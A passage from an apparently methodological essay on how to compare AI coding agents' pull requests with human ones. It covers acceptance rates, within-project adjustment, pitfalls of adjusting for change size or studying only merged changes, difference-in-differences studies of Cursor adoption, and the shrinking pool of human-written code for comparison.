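The first two rows of the table of studies show the same acceptance rate for human requests, but agents are 22 points behind in one and 6 points behind in the other. Pham and Ghaleb appear to have used the same 6,618 human requests as Li and colleagues. Those requests came from projects with at least 500 stars, while Pham and Ghaleb's agent requests came from projects with more than 100 stars. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed agent requests in projects with at least 500 stars, of which 61% were merged. If these are part of Pham and Ghaleb's sample, the less popular projects must have merged about 85%. In that case, most of the apparent improvement comes from adding projects that accept agents' work more readily.

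In infrastructure code, comparing changes within the same project reverses the result for silent agents. The table gives the difference from the human acceptance rate in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

| | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | +8.5 (±4.5) | −2.6 (±4.9) |
| Adjusted for size, software tool and month | +6.2 (±2.5) | −4.2 (±3.5) |
| Also compared within the same project | −4.0 (±2.4) | −10.4 (±4.7) |

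Silent agents worked mostly in projects with high acceptance rates. Projects with silent-agent changes merged 86.2% of human changes, compared with 75.6% in other projects. Adjusting for the type of change did not alter the gaps within projects. Human acceptance ranges only from 85% to 92% across the eleven types of infrastructure change, so a different mix of tasks could not change the overall human rate much.

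Russo found that projects differ more in how they treat agents than in how they treat people. Across 280 projects, the variation between projects in how long requests stayed open was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people (1.41 to 2.18), and rejection also varied more for agents. It is therefore essential to compare agents with people within the same project, but the result is still an average across projects where agents' outcomes differ widely.

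### What to adjust for, and what to leave alone

A fair comparison adjusts for factors that were settled before the agent started, such as the type of task, the project and the developer's experience. Experience matters because experienced developers may choose different tasks for an agent and may also get their work accepted more easily. Watanabe and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each developer's work with and without Claude Code, which left a gap of 7 points in acceptance rate. Developers still chose which tasks to give Claude Code, so differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap.

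Researchers have to measure a developer's experience using only work from before the developer adopted an agent. Li and colleagues describe a developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 human-written ones in three years. Counting all 340 would overstate the developer's experience, because an agent wrote almost half of them.

An agent helps determine the length of its finished change, so comparing only changes of equal length can hide a difference in performance. Suppose a person and an agent each do the same 100 tasks, and reviewers accept 90% of short changes and 60% of long ones, whoever wrote them. The person writes 80 short changes and 20 long ones, and the agent writes 40 short and 60 long. Reviewers then accept 84 of the person's changes and 72 of the agent's. Comparing only changes of equal length would show no difference, although the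 agent had 12 fewer changes accepted because it wrote more long ones.

Barrak and colleagues adjusted the −4.0-point gap in infrastructure code for lines and files changed, so the true gap may be larger if silent agents wrote more than the job required. But some of the agents' changes were probably longer because developers gave them bigger jobs, in which case ignoring size would be unfair to the agents. Estimating the job's size before work starts, as in the forecasts METR collected, would solve this problem.

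The number of review rounds and the number of saved edits have the same problem. Yu and colleagues found that, within the same projects, the acceptance rate for Copilot's requests was 36 points higher when they had a human co-author. The difference fell to 24 points after adjusting for the number of saved edits, and to about 5 points when only requests with several edits were compared. They concluded that no clear benefit from co-authors remained. But if a co-author helps by adding edits that finish the job, adjusting for edits removes that benefit from the estimate. The last comparison also included only 38 Copilot requests without a co-author, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

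Studying only merged changes is a less obvious adjustment of this kind, because the agent's work affects what gets merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent changes with 2,275 merged human changes and found that the agents' changes led to bugs about as often or less often. But projects in the data had merged only 38% of Devin's attempts, so reviewers had probably already removed many of the bugs. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) collected 627,497 pull requests from 21,410 projects and also kept only merged ones. Merged changes are suitable for studying the tests projects accept, which was the paper's purpose, but they can't show how good the agents' attempts were.

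Pham and Ghaleb found that later changes removed 7.3% of the functions and classes (named blocks of code) that agents added and 4.1% of those that people added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Part of this difference in timing may come from the short record, because Codex wrote 65% of the agent requests and the data cover only its first eleven weeks. The data end before any code it wrote in July was 34 days old.

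The infrastructure data are inconclusive on security. Silent agents widened someone's access permissions in 14.2% of changes, compared with 9.8% for people, but the difference was within the margin of error.

### Projects before and after they adopt Cursor

Another approach is to follow whole projects, regardless of who wrote each change. A difference-in-differences study compares how much projects change after adopting a tool with how much similar projects change without it. If adopters' output rises by 50% while the others' rises by 20%, the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more output. This comparison cancels out permanent differences between projects and trends that affect all of them.

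In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) used this method on 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They dated each project's adoption by its first Cursor settings file. They chose 1,380 comparison projects in the same programming languages, using propensity scores based on each project's age and its recent and past activity.

| Outcome | Average change after adoption | Standard error, percentage points |
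|---|---|---|
| Saved edits (commits) per month | +3% | 4 |
| Lines of code added per month | +29% | 14 |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30% | 7 |
| Complexity of the code | +42% | 8 |

Projects added nearly four times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months, while the extra warnings and complexity persisted.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that adopters would have developed like the comparison projects if they had not adopted Cursor. He and colleagues found no significant difference in trends before adoption, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out selection by timing. For example, a team might install Cursor in the same month it starts a major new feature. Its output would then jump and fall back even if Cursor had no effect, and this bias would not show up in the trends before adoption.

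A settings file also shows only that someone tried Cursor, so the estimates include projects whose developers soon stopped using it. The estimates are therefore similar to an as-assigned comparison, except that nobody assigned Cursor at random. Warnings and complexity increased more in projects where the people who edited the settings file also wrote most of the code, which makes Cursor a more likely cause.

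The quality results partly reflect the amount of code. In a second model that followed changes in project size more closely, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. Both models adjust for the number of lines in the project, which Cursor can increase, so neither estimates Cursor's total effect on quality. Half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three or fewer contributors, and large teams with stricter reviews might get different results.

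Some projects already use AI editors when they adopt coding agents, so the benchmark is changing as well. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the method to more independent agents. Projects with no earlier sign of AI tools added 77% more lines per month after adoption, while those that already used an AI editor showed no clear change. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43% respectively. Some measures had already diverged before adoption, so these results are less reliable than those for Cursor.

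### When people write almost none of the code

All of these comparisons need enough human work of the same kind, and such work is disappearing in some places. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, Claude's share of the code entering the company's main codebase was in the low single digits, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, had stopped writing code by hand by January 2026.

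The code changes that people still write are unlikely to be typical. Their record will look poor if they step in only when the AI has failed, because they get the hardest changes, and excellent if they mostly correct a word here and there. A raw comparison would therefore reveal little about whether people or AI are better at ordinary programming.

Stratifying by task doesn't help much when one group has almost no changes in a stratum. Suppose a company makes 850 routine changes and people write 10 of them. A single faulty change would move the human failure rate from zero to 10%. If people wrote no routine changes, there would be no overlap between the groups on that work, and the current data couldn't show how the AI compares with people on the work it does now, which is usually the easier question to answer.

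Human-written changes for comparison showed early signs of becoming scarce in 2025. Watanabe and colleagues had to drop 176 of their 743 Claude Code pull requests because they could not find enough human pull requests by the same authors in the same projects, even after searching back to April 2024. Human changes are also becoming harder to identify, because a developer can paste in an AI's code without leaving a trace. Barrak and colleagues therefore define human changes as those with no sign of an agent.

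A company could maintain a human benchmark by assigning a small random share of its routine changes to people, though METR found that many developers no longer want to work without AI. Without one, the company would have to compare today's AI with human records from a few years ago, when the code, tools and reviewers' standards may have been different.
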